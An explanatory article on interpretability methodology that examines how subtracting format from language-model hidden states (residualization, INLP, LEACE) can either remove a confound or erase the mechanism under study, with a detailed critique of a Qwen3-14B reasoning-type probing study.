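# Removing format from a language model's internal states: when it corrects a finding and when it erases the behaviour being studied

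## What does it mean to remove format from a model's internal states?

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts how it continues. To make that prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, try to find out what those numbers represent. Numbers that seem to reflect how the model reasons may reflect only the question's format, such as its length, its template, or whether it came with answer options. A common remedy is to estimate how much of each number can be predicted from format, subtract that part, and analyse the remainder. This helps if format was only obscuring the model's reasoning, but if the model uses format to choose how it reasons, the subtraction can remove the mechanism under study.

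### Hidden states and linear probes

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer has two steps. Attention brings information from other tokens to each token, and a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the vector already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, who leave out some rescaling, layer ℓ computes

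h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The vector h(ℓ) that the model computes for a token at layer ℓ is that token's *hidden state*. Qwen3-4B, a fairly small open model, has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers, so a prompt of 300 tokens yields 10,800 hidden states. Researchers often use only those of the prompt's last token. Models of this kind read from left to right, and the last token is the only one whose hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. (Engineers call the running sum in these equations the "residual stream". The name has nothing to do with residualization, the statistical procedure that removes format.)

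People can seldom tell what a single number in a hidden state means. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) addressed this problem by training a linear classifier to predict a label from the hidden states of one layer in an image-recognition network, leaving the network unchanged. They called such a classifier a probe and compared it to a thermometer that can be inserted at many layers to test whether each holds any information about a chosen factor.

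For a label with two values, a *linear probe* multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a probe of this type on Qwen3-4B to predict whether the model's code would pass its tests. The input was the hidden state at the last token of the programming problem, before the model had written any code. That hidden state has 2,560 numbers, but three are enough to illustrate the calculation. With h = (0.8, −1.2, 0.3), weights w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1, the total is 1.6 + 1.2 + 0 − 1 = 1.8, and σ(1.8) is about 0.86, so the probe predicts a pass. Training chooses w and b to fit examples with known labels, and accuracy is the share of new examples the probe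 gets right.

### What high accuracy leaves open

An accurate probe shows that the label can be decoded from the hidden states, but not which information the probe uses to do so. Suppose longer programming problems are also harder. A probe could then predict failure quite well from the part of the hidden state that encodes length, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model can predict its own errors.

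Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses simple arithmetic to show that a probe can detect a concept perfectly while also responding to something else. Let T be the concept and N a nuisance variable that may occur with it, each either 0 or 1. One probe gives the score T, and another gives T + 0.5N. The second probe's scores are 1 or 1.5 when T is 1, and 0 or 0.5 when T is 0, so a cut-off at 0.75 separates the two groups perfectly for both probes. Accuracy therefore can't reveal that the second probe also responds to N.

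Training can make a classifier use the nuisance even when the concept's own features are enough, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume a favourable case, in which the concept has its own separate coordinates in the hidden state and these alone allow perfect accuracy. If other coordinates predict the label on just the examples nearest the boundary between the classes, giving weight to those coordinates widens the gap between the classes. A training method that seeks the widest gap will therefore use them.

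A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. Researchers train the probe and the model separately, and Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that nothing in the procedure links what the probe finds to what the model does with it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, with no later layer using it.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced an early check on whether a probe has found grammar in the hidden states or has simply learned the grammar task by itself. Its *control task* keeps the words and the set of 45 part-of-speech tags but gives each word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. "Walk" might be tagged as an adjective throughout. The probe can succeed only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real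 task minus accuracy on the control task, and they count a probe as informative when the difference is large. They argue that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the hidden states it is given.

The method suits properties of words, but Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to hidden states along a model's written reasoning. It gives the same random label to all states at the same position, so a control probe can succeed only by recovering the position.

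But a control task, which gives every prompt a random label, mainly catches probes that memorise. A probe can read format without memorising, because format is present in the hidden states. Such a probe will pass on the real labels and fail on the random ones, so its selectivity will look excellent. Catching it requires a baseline that predicts the labels from format itself. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) builds such a baseline by training a classifier on features of the question text alone, such as length and keywords, and counts a hidden-state probe as evidence about the model only to the extent that it beats that classifier.

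### Four things that tend to travel together

*Format* is how a task is presented: its template, length, layout and number of answer options. *Dataset source* is the benchmark (a published collection of test questions) that an example comes from. *Reasoning type* is a property of the task. In a deductive task, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In an inductive task, the answer is a generalisation from observed cases, and in an abductive task, it is the best explanation for an observation. *Reasoning strategy* is what the model does to reach an answer, which may not match the task's reasoning type.

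A task might read, "Every key on this ring opens a door on the second floor. The brass key is on the ring. On which floor is its door?" Adding four options, (A) basement, (B) first floor, (C) second floor and (D) third floor, changes only the format, and the task is still deductive. The task's author could also keep the options and change the reasoning type, by writing instead that eleven of the twelve keys have turned out to open doors on the second floor and asking where the twelfth key's door most likely is.

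| Version of the task | Format | Reasoning type | Strategies that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brass key, open question | No options | Deductive | Derive the floor from the two statements |
| Brass key, with options | Four options | Deductive | Derive the floor and look up its letter, or test the options one by one |
| Twelfth key, with options | Four options | Inductive | Generalise from eleven keys and look up the letter, or test the options one by one |

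All three versions could come from one benchmark or from three, so source can also vary independently. The last column lists only strategies a model might use. The wording of the task doesn't determine which one it does use, so a researcher has to study the model to find out.

In practice the four seldom vary independently. Researchers who compare reasoning types usually take each type from a different benchmark, and each benchmark has its own format. If all the deductive prompts come from one benchmark, the labels "deductive" and "from that benchmark" apply to exactly the same prompts, so a probe for one label is also a probe for the other. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) took each reasoning type from a different benchmark in its study of the model Qwen3-14B.

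### Subtracting the part that format predicts

*Residualization* is the usual way to take format out. The researcher first describes the format of each prompt i as a short list of numbers f(i), for instance 1 or 0 for whether it has options, followed by its length in tokens. A regression then finds, for every number in the hidden state, the weighted sum of these format variables that predicts it best. Put together, the predictions form a vector ĥ(i), and the researcher keeps the difference:

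ĥ(i) = c + B f(i)

r(i) = h(i) − ĥ(i)

The constants c and the weights B come from the regression. The residual is the hidden state minus the part predicted from format.

Suppose the only format variable is whether a prompt has options, and one number in the hidden state averages 5 over prompts with options and 2 over prompts without. An ordinary regression on this yes-or-no variable predicts these two averages, and subtracting the predictions leaves the residuals. A prompt with options whose number is 5.8 has a residual of 0.8, and a prompt without options whose number is 1.5 has a residual of −0.5. This removes the gap of 3 between the two groups and keeps how each prompt differs from the average for its format.

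Di Cicco applied the procedure to prompt length, with a separate regression for each of the 2,560 numbers. He fitted the regressions on the training examples only, subtracted their predictions from both the training and test examples, and trained a new probe on the residuals. The technique is also used outside language models and for variables other than format. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) splits hidden states in the same way, using simpler word vectors as the predictor. In neuroscience, *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* regresses magnetic brain signals on features of the display, including its average brightness, and then decodes from the residuals.

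The researcher then compares the new probe with the old one. If accuracy holds up, the probe did not depend on format, at least as far as the chosen variables and a linear fit capture it. If accuracy drops to chance, the researcher may conclude that the original probe was reading format all along. Di Cicco explains the reasoning behind such comparisons by saying that residualization separates what the extra variable can account for from what is "genuinely the representation's own", but this claims more than the regression establishes. Regression separates the parts of a hidden state that format predicts from the parts it doesn't. It does not show whether the model uses either part, and the model computed the predictable part just as much as the rest.

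### When a surface feature is also the reason

Suppose a researcher takes deductive tasks from a benchmark with answer options and inductive tasks from a benchmark without them, then tests two models. The first solves every task the same way, and its hidden states differ between the two sets only because they encode whether the prompt contains options. The second works through the options one by one when they are present and builds an answer from scratch when they are not. In both models, a probe perfectly distinguishes the deductive tasks from the inductive ones. Its accuracy falls to chance once the researcher subtracts whatever the presence of options predicts, because every deductive prompt has options and no inductive prompt does. Concluding that the model reasons the same way on both sets of tasks would be right for the first model but wrong for the second, where the presence of options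 is a surface feature of the prompt and also the reason the model's behaviour changes.

Statisticians have long dealt with this difficulty under other names. A *confounder* is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, invent a population in which half the people exercise, and none of these become overweight or develop heart disease. Among the rest, a third are overweight and a third, independently, have heart disease. Heart disease then affects one person in six overall but one in three of the overweight, even though weight does not cause it. Exercise is the confounder. Among people who do not exercise, the rate is one in three whatever their weight, so comparing only those people correctly removes the misleading association.

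A *mediator* is a step between a cause and its effect. Hardt and Recht discuss graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when the university admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male ones, although four of its six largest departments admitted women at the higher rate. Men and women tended to apply to different departments, and some departments rejected far more people than others, so department choice is a mediator between gender and admission. Comparing men and women within each department is a sensible way to study how departments treated their applicants. But it removes the part of gender's effect that passes through department choice, so it is an error when estimating gender's total effect on the chance of admission. Statisticians call this error *overadjustment*.

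With the uniform model, the researcher faces the same problem as someone studying weight and heart disease. The choice of benchmark determines both the reasoning type and the format, and format affects the hidden states, so subtracting format removes a misleading link between reasoning type and hidden states. With the model that switches, format is more like the choice of department, because the benchmark affects the model's strategy through the answer options it prints. If the researcher is asking whether answer options change how a model reasons, format is the cause under study, and subtracting it leaves no effect to measure.

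## What happened when format was removed from Qwen3-14B's hidden states?

Sahoo and colleagues ran an experiment similar to this example, but with three reasoning types instead of two. They tested whether Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers, reasons differently about deductive, inductive and abductive tasks. A probe distinguished the three types perfectly, but its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers subtracted format. They concluded that the probe had been detecting format and that the model uses much the same strategy on every task. The experiment shows that the perfect score was not evidence of type-specific reasoning, but it gives little reason to believe that the model's strategy is similar across tasks.

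### Three benchmarks, three labels

The tasks came from three benchmarks, and each task was assigned the reasoning type that its benchmark is supposed to test. LogiQA 2.0 contains logic questions about short passages, and ARC-Challenge contains science questions. In αNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains two observations.

| Benchmark | Label | Answer options | Tasks | Correct answers |
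|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | 4 | 250 | 183 (73.2%) |
| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | 4 | 250 | 234 (93.6%) |
| αNLI | Abductive | 2 | 250 | 228 (91.2%) |

Every prompt used the same template, with instructions to think step by step and then give the letter of the answer. The researchers switched off Qwen3-14B's "thinking" mode, in which it writes a separate block of reasoning before it replies. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, at every layer, and trained one probe per layer to predict the reasoning type. To measure accuracy, they split the tasks into five parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four.

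In the earliest layers, the probes did little better than chance, which is one in three. This is expected because all the prompts end in the same words, so the last token starts out as the same vector and differs between prompts only after attention has brought in information from earlier tokens. Accuracy then climbed to 100% at layer 32, where the hidden states of the correctly answered tasks formed three clusters, with fewer than 1.5% of points inside another cluster's region.

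Sahoo and colleagues then tested whether the probe was detecting something other than reasoning. A probe trained to predict the dataset source also reached 100%. When they dropped αNLI and kept only the two four-option benchmarks, the probe for reasoning type was still nearly perfect. Finally, they used ridge regression (ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights) to remove the parts of the hidden states that could be predicted from the task's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response. New probes trained on what remained scored about 33.5% for both reasoning type and source.

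### Subtracting source also subtracts the label

In this dataset, source and reasoning type are the same variable. Including source among the format variables therefore subtracted everything in the hidden states that the reasoning-type label could predict, including the average difference between the types. The linear probe was bound to collapse however the model reasoned, as it did for both the uniform model and the one that switches strategy.

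Sahoo and colleagues concede part of this in their limitations, writing that regressing out source can explain nearly all the variance, "potentially removing genuine signal alongside format information". They suggest a milder analysis that subtracts only option count and response length, but leave it to future work.

Judging by the paper's other results, the probe's accuracy would probably stay high after adjusting for option count and response length. The probe separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly although both have four options, so option count can't be what distinguishes them. Response length might contribute, but it would be surprising if it accounted for the whole separation. It is also a strange thing to adjust for, since the model writes its response after computing the hidden state. High accuracy after the adjustment would count against the idea that format, in the ordinary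 sense of layout, length and number of options, drives the result.

High accuracy after the milder subtraction wouldn't show that the model reasons in different ways either. Science questions and logic passages also differ in subject and vocabulary, and Sahoo and colleagues use these differences to explain the near-perfect separation of LogiQA from ARC. But a question's subject is part of its content, so "format" is a misleading name for it. Their data show only that the hidden states identify the benchmark.

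### The figure for option count

The researchers also trained a classifier to predict reasoning type using only the number of answer options, not the hidden states, and they report an accuracy of 33.3%. Such a classifier should be able to reach 66.7%. Two options always mean an abductive task, so it should get all 250 of those right. Four options could mean a deductive or an inductive task, and answering "deductive" every time would be right on 250 of those 500.

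(250 + 250) / 750 = 66.7%

A classifier can score 33.3% by ignoring the option count and naming the same type for every task. Sahoo and colleagues nonetheless cite this score as confirmation that the difference between two and four options is easy to exploit. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the code or the write-up. This doesn't affect the residuals, because source already determines the number of options, but it means the paper understates how well the option count predicts task type.

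### Does the written reasoning follow the labels?

To test the claim about a uniform strategy against the model's behaviour, the researchers examined its traces, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. They wrote a short description, called an anchor, for each reasoning type. The deductive anchor describes applying a known rule to reach a necessary conclusion and lists terms such as "syllogisms" and "modus ponens". The abductive anchor describes weighing competing explanations and "ruling out alternatives". The researchers used the model's last-layer hidden states to turn the anchors and traces into vectors, then assigned each trace to the anchor whose vector pointed in the most similar direction.

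The assigned type matched the benchmark's label for 42.5% of traces, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Sahoo and colleagues call this only marginally above chance and infer that the model does not adapt its reasoning to the task.

The gap is small, but it is very unlikely to be luck. They don't state how many traces they scored. If it was the 645 correctly answered tasks, the standard error under chance and the distance from chance are

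√(⅓ × ⅔ / 645) ≈ 0.0186

(0.425 − 0.333) / 0.0186 ≈ 4.9

A gap of 4.9 standard errors would arise by chance less than once in a million times. With only 300 traces, the same gap would be 3.4 standard errors, which would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Because the correct answers are not evenly spread over the benchmarks, always choosing "inductive" would match 36.3% of the 645 traces, but 42.5% is more than three standard errors above that too. The researchers say in their methods section that agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy to the task type, so by their own criterion the result counts against their conclusion.

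The agreement isn't good evidence of adaptation either. An αNLI task consists of two competing explanations, so a trace about it will discuss them, and that alone could bring the trace closer to the abductive anchor. The confound that undermines the probe can therefore inflate the agreement too.

A deeper problem is that low agreement with the labels does not imply uniformity. Suppose the model eliminates options one by one on LogiQA, applies known scientific principles on ARC, and answers αNLI by analogy with familiar situations. Those strategies are closest to the abductive, deductive and inductive anchors respectively, so agreement would be zero even though the model used a different strategy on each benchmark. To support the claim of uniformity, the researchers would have to show that traces from all three benchmarks are matched to the three anchors in similar proportions. Their plot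 offers some support, since the traces cluster only weakly by benchmark. But a crude measure would also produce weak clustering, and this one compares long, concrete passages with short lists of abstract terms, using vectors that the model computes to predict the next token.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hand-written anchors may miss subtle differences, and they propose counting explicit syllogisms, eliminated hypotheses and enumerated patterns instead. They also acknowledge that the benchmarks match the reasoning types imperfectly. They argue that this strengthens their case, because a probe that predicts noisy labels perfectly is probably detecting the source benchmark. This is a fair point about the probe, but noisy labels also limit trace agreement. If an ARC question actually calls for deduction, a model that deduces the answer is counted as a mismatch.

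### Fifteen steered tasks

The last experiment tested whether the differences between the three clusters affect what the model does. It used *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states while it writes. Sahoo and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of one reasoning type from that of another, scaled the resulting direction, and added it at layer 32. They did this on 15 tasks the model had got wrong and counted how many it now got right. For comparison, they repeated this with 20 random directions of the same size.

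The targeted direction corrected 40.0% of the tasks, or 6 of 15. The random directions corrected 31.7% on average, which is 95 of 300 attempts. Five of the 20 did at least as well as the targeted one, and the researchers computed

p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

The p-value estimates how often a direction with no special role would do as well as the targeted one. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05. Sahoo and colleagues took the result to confirm that the geometry has no functional link to reasoning.

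An experiment of this size had little chance of finding such a link. The observed difference is one and a quarter tasks. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the targeted direction could reach significance only by beating all of them. As a rough guide, assuming each random direction corrects each task independently with a probability of 31.7%, a targeted direction would beat all 20 about one time in ten if its true rate were 40%, three times in ten if it were 50%, and a little more than half the time if it were 60%. Detecting a true difference between 31.7% and 40% with the usual 80% probability would take about 250 wrong answers, even if the random rate were known exactly. Qwen3-14B gave only 105 wrong answers in the whole dataset.

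The experiment also tested the question only indirectly. A vector could change how the model reasons and still leave the answer wrong, and on a two-option task any disturbance that flips a wrong answer makes it right. The researchers also looked at whether steering changed the type of reasoning, but report only that the rates for targeted and random directions were "comparable". They ran the main test at layer 32, where the probe was most accurate, although steering at earlier layers produced larger shifts. Those shifts were still no larger than the ones random directions produced at the same layers. In a further test, they pushed the model towards two types of reasoning at once. Its output lost coherence every time, both with these vectors and with pairs of random ones, so the test couldn't reveal a difference between them.

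Failures to steer are hard to interpret even in a much larger study. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe detected these failures modestly well, with 71.6% accuracy compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Liu tried 29 ways of correcting the failures by steering on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Even with that many questions, Liu estimates that a single test has roughly 20% power, and relies on the agreement among all 29.

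But when Liu removed the same kind of direction from the hidden states, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. A second version of the removal had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect, so the finding is tentative. If it holds, a model can depend on information in a direction that is useless for steering. Liu also confirmed that the steering method worked by using it on refusals, which other researchers had already steered. Sahoo and colleagues report no such check, so their null result could also mean that the vector was too weak or in the wrong place.

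### One model, with thinking switched off

All these results come from Qwen3-14B with thinking disabled. Sahoo and colleagues disabled it because long reasoning blocks would introduce more format differences. That is reasonable for a study of what the prompt contributes, but it leaves out the mode in which the model has the most room to use different strategies. The probed hidden states also come from before the model has written anything. The researchers call for replication in other model families before anyone treats the uniform strategy as general.

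They recommend that anyone who probes across datasets report how accurately a probe predicts the source, alongside its accuracy for the concept of interest. They also recommend residualizing format as a standard control and including random directions in every steering experiment. Finally, they recommend that benchmark designers write deductive, inductive and abductive tasks with the same layout, option count and vocabulary.

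The source probe takes little compute and would reveal the problem immediately, and matched tasks would remove it. Residualizing source, by contrast, will give the same null result in every study that takes each type from its own benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues say their result generalises to any such study, and it does, but only because the result doesn't depend on the model.

Testing random directions would also have helped to assess a study that reached the opposite conclusion. Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a separate vector for each of three reasoning types from hidden states recorded during successful and failed attempts at a task. Adding the deductive vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on deductive tasks from 48.95% to 55.22%, and adding the abductive vector raised its accuracy on abductive tasks from 32.27% to 39.19%.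 The three vectors were nearly perpendicular, which Wang and Lei take as a sign that the model represents the types separately.

But unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and Wang and Lei also took each type of reasoning from a different dataset. Their main comparison is with the unsteered model, so it doesn't show how much steering in a random direction would have helped. When they averaged over five sampled answers, the abductive gain shrank to a tenth of a point. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, all three vectors raised accuracy from 76.3% to between 77.8% and 78.3%. This looks more like a general improvement in answering than three distinct kinds of reasoning.

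### What a perfect probe is worth

No direct replication of the Qwen3-14B experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest follow-up is *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, 2026), which compared knowledge-heavy subjects, such as anatomy, with reasoning-heavy subjects, such as formal logic, in five models. Within each of its two main question sets, all questions shared one template and had the same number of options, and the main tests used subjects left out of the probe's training data.

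One of their analyses resembles the milder subtraction that Sahoo and colleagues did not try. They regressed out six simple features of the prompt, such as its length in tokens. Every statistically significant probe result disappeared in one question set, but significant results remained in four of the five models in the other. They also tested a stronger subtraction, based on the prompt's wording, by planting artificial differences of known size in one model's hidden states. The probe missed all ten differences at each size up to two standard deviations and five of the ten at four standard deviations, so a null result after subtraction doesn't rule out a sizeable signal.

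In their most telling control, which concerns raw accuracy, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad divided 16 subjects into two groups by alphabetical order, which has no bearing on reasoning. A probe trained on examples from every subject still separated the groups with a score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. When they held out whole subjects, the score fell to 0.57, not significantly above chance. Sahoo and colleagues had examples from all three benchmarks in both training and test data, so their probe could have learned any three labels attached to those benchmarks, however arbitrary. They could not have held out a benchmark, because each reasoning type had only one.

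A probe can predict such labels from the prompt's text alone. In the same follow-up, a probe on the prompt's wording scored 0.755. Matched probes on hidden states scored between 0.773 and 0.825, but the improvement was not significant in any model. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes a similar case in Qwen3-0.6B. Even with prompt lengths matched, a single direction separated reasoning tasks from factual recall as well as a probe on all 1,024 numbers in the hidden state, but a classifier using only the words also did well.

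Studies that loosen the tie between label and source do find some structure related to reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* covers 25 tasks, with several for each type of reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes transferred somewhat better between tasks of the same type than between types (0.71 against 0.65, where 0.5 is chance), though tasks of the same type may also share wording. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes identified individual reasoning operations within a trace much better than a classifier given only their position, and continued to work on two new datasets. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) takes its labels from the strategy the model writes out. Its baseline preserves how often each strategy occurs for each kind of problem, so a probe can't beat it just by recognising the problem.

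## What does residualization take out, and what does it leave behind?

Residualization takes an especially simple form when the variable to remove is dataset source. The researcher describes each prompt's source by a row of zeros with a single 1, which marks the benchmark the prompt came from. (Statisticians call this one-hot coding.) As in the earlier example with answer options, the regression then predicts each group's average. For a prompt i from source s,

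ĥ(i) = m(s)

r(i) = h(i) − m(s)

where m(s) is the average hidden state of the prompts from that source. The residuals from each source therefore average exactly zero. Adding response length or option count to the regression would change individual residuals but not these averages, because ordinary regression leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every variable in it.

### Why a linear probe has to fail

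If each reasoning type comes from its own benchmark, the deductive, inductive and abductive residuals each average zero too. A linear probe gives each prompt a score w · r(i) + b, so its average score in every class is b, whatever the weights w. Training minimises a loss, which penalises wrong or uncertain predictions. The usual losses are convex (they curve upward as the score changes), so the average loss over a class can't be lower than the loss at the class's average score (Jensen's inequality). Giving every prompt the same score b would therefore give a loss at least as low as any choice of weights would.

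The converse also holds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss if and only if the class averages are equal. This theorem comes from work on LEACE, an erasure method described below. He, Li and colleagues applied LEACE to image data for 85 pairs of attributes and four networks, then trained probes for the erased attribute on the same data. Every probe scored exactly at chance, so the score gave no information about the networks.

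The theorem concerns the loss and doesn't rule out above-chance accuracy. Suppose three deductive prompts have residuals of −1, −1 and 2, and three inductive prompts have residuals of 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, yet the rule "inductive if positive" is right for four of the six. Ordinary training wouldn't find that rule, because its two errors are large and a convex loss penalizes them heavily.

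Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the weights and so leaves behind a fraction λ / (n + λ) of each class's offset from the overall average, where n is the number of examples per class and λ is the penalty. Their dataset had 250 examples per class, so if the penalty was 1, about 1/251 of each offset remained. If two equally common, normally distributed classes had averages ten standard deviations apart, the subtraction would shrink that gap to 0.04 standard deviations, and the best linear rule would classify 50.8% of examples correctly.

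### Three models that the subtraction cannot tell apart

A toy example with two numbers per hidden state shows how much the collapse can hide. The first number encodes format and is 1 for prompts with answer options and −1 for prompts without them. The second encodes which of two strategies the model uses. A *format-only* model has just one strategy, so its second number is always 0. The strategy depends on reasoning type in a *type-following* model and on format in a *format-following* model.

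| Prompt | Format-only | Type-following | Format-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive, with options | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Deductive, no options | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Inductive, with options | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Inductive, no options | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

If all the deductive tasks have options and none of the inductive tasks do, the researcher sees only the top and bottom rows. In those rows, the type-following and format-following models have identical hidden states. Subtracting each format's average gives (0, 0) everywhere for all three models.

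Crossed data, which include every reasoning type in every format, fill in the middle rows. In the type-following model, the hidden states for prompts with options now average (1, 0), and subtracting that average leaves a second number of 1 for deductive tasks and −1 for inductive ones. A probe for reasoning type succeeds on this model and fails on the format-only model, as it should. Because format no longer predicts type, a probe on the original hidden states gives the same answers, so the subtraction is unnecessary.

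Even with crossed data, the format-following model's residuals are still (0, 0) in every row, so subtraction removes the change of strategy along with the format. To find that change, a researcher has to compare prompts with and without options before subtracting anything, and also needs behavioural evidence that the second number reflects a strategy.

Biologists have the same problem when they pool data from many laboratories. Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, trained a network to identify which of 16 genes was altered in a mouse from a scan of its skull. It was right for 84.8% of the test mice. But each gene label came from only one of eight studies, and a classifier given only records such as the study and the strain of mouse reached 72.0%. The network's errors also followed the records, since 18 of the 20 confused genes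 from the same study and strain.

Six of the 16 genes each came from a study that included no other gene. Subtracting each study's average would remove everything a linear probe could use to recognise those six, just as subtracting source does for reasoning types. The other ten came from two studies with several genes each, so some differences between those genes would survive. Schuler and Schuler conclude that changing the model can't solve the problem, because when labels are nested within sources, the data can't be used to tell whether a prediction reflects biology or source. They recommend comparing samples within a source wherever the data allow it.

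### When format and label only partly overlap

Most datasets lie between complete overlap and full crossing. Let ρ be the correlation between a two-valued format and a two-valued label. Format then predicts a share ρ² of the label's variance, and residualization leaves the remaining 1 − ρ².

| Correlation ρ | Label variance left (1 − ρ²) | Exceptions per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 500 |
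| 0.9 | 19% | 50 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 5 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

The last column assumes equal numbers of deductive and inductive prompts and equal numbers with and without options. An exception is a deductive prompt without options or an inductive prompt with them. At ρ = 0.99, only five prompts in a thousand are exceptions, and without them the effects of reasoning type and format could not be separated. Estimates of the difference between the types are about seven times less precise than they would be with crossed data.

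Residualization can also damage a signal that has nothing to do with format. Suppose one number in the hidden state averages 2 for deductive prompts and 0 for inductive ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and is unaffected by format. A probe on this number is right 84% of the time. If ρ is 0.9, then 95% of the prompts with options are deductive, so the number averages 1.9 over prompts with options and 0.1 over those without. Subtracting these averages leaves a typical deductive prompt with 0.1 and a typical inductive prompt with −0.1. Only the exceptions stay far apart, with deductive prompts without options averaging 1.9 and inductive prompts with options averaging −1.9. The probe's accuracy falls to 56%, and a researcher could easily mistake that drop for proof that the probe had relied on format.

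Adjusting the label can be clearer than adjusting the hidden states. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) studied a model that reads molecules as strings of text, and worried that probes for chemical properties were picking up features of the string, such as its length. They predicted each property from the string features, subtracted that prediction from the property, and tested whether the unchanged hidden states could predict the rest. If format and label overlapped completely, the adjusted label would be zero for every prompt, and the researcher would see that nothing was left to predict.

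### Residualization, INLP and LEACE

Residualization is a method of *concept erasure*, altering hidden states so that a chosen class of classifiers can no longer recover a variable. For a two-valued format with equally many prompts of each kind, residualization moves both groups halfway towards each other, so that their averages meet. *Oracle LEACE*, a technical note from the AI research group EleutherAI, proves that this is the smallest change, in squared distance, that removes all linear correlation with the variable. The method is called "oracle" because it has to know the format of every prompt it alters.

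Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), needs format labels only while the researcher is building the eraser. The researcher

1. trains a linear classifier to predict format, which gives a weight vector w;
2. removes the direction w from every hidden state, replacing h with h − w(w · h)/(w · w);
3. trains a new classifier on the result and repeats until classifiers do no better than chance.

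One round of removal is seldom enough to take out all the information about format. Suppose the average internal states for prompts with and without options differ by (2, 1), but the classifier uses only the first number because the second is noisy. Removing the first number still leaves a difference of 1 in the second, which the next classifier can use. Each round removes one dimension, which may also contain information unrelated to format.

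The theorem about averages suggests removing the direction (2, 1) itself, which makes the averages coincide in a single step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on word vectors containing information about gender. One projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also works in one step, but it takes the spread of the data into account to keep the change small. It first rescales the hidden states so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. It then removes the direction in which the format averages differ, and finally undoes the rescaling:

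r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the hidden state vary together. P projects onto the direction to remove.

| Method | What it does to a hidden state | Dimensions lost (two formats) | Needs the format of new prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residualization | Subtracts the average for its format | None | Yes |
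| INLP | Removes one classifier's direction after another | One per round | No |
| LEACE | Removes one direction after rescaling | One | No |

When each source has its own reasoning type, all three methods remove reasoning type along with source. With three sources, LEACE would remove at most two of the 5,120 dimensions in Qwen3-14B's hidden states, but those two contain every difference between the class averages. Switching to a method that removes less therefore can't fix the experiment.

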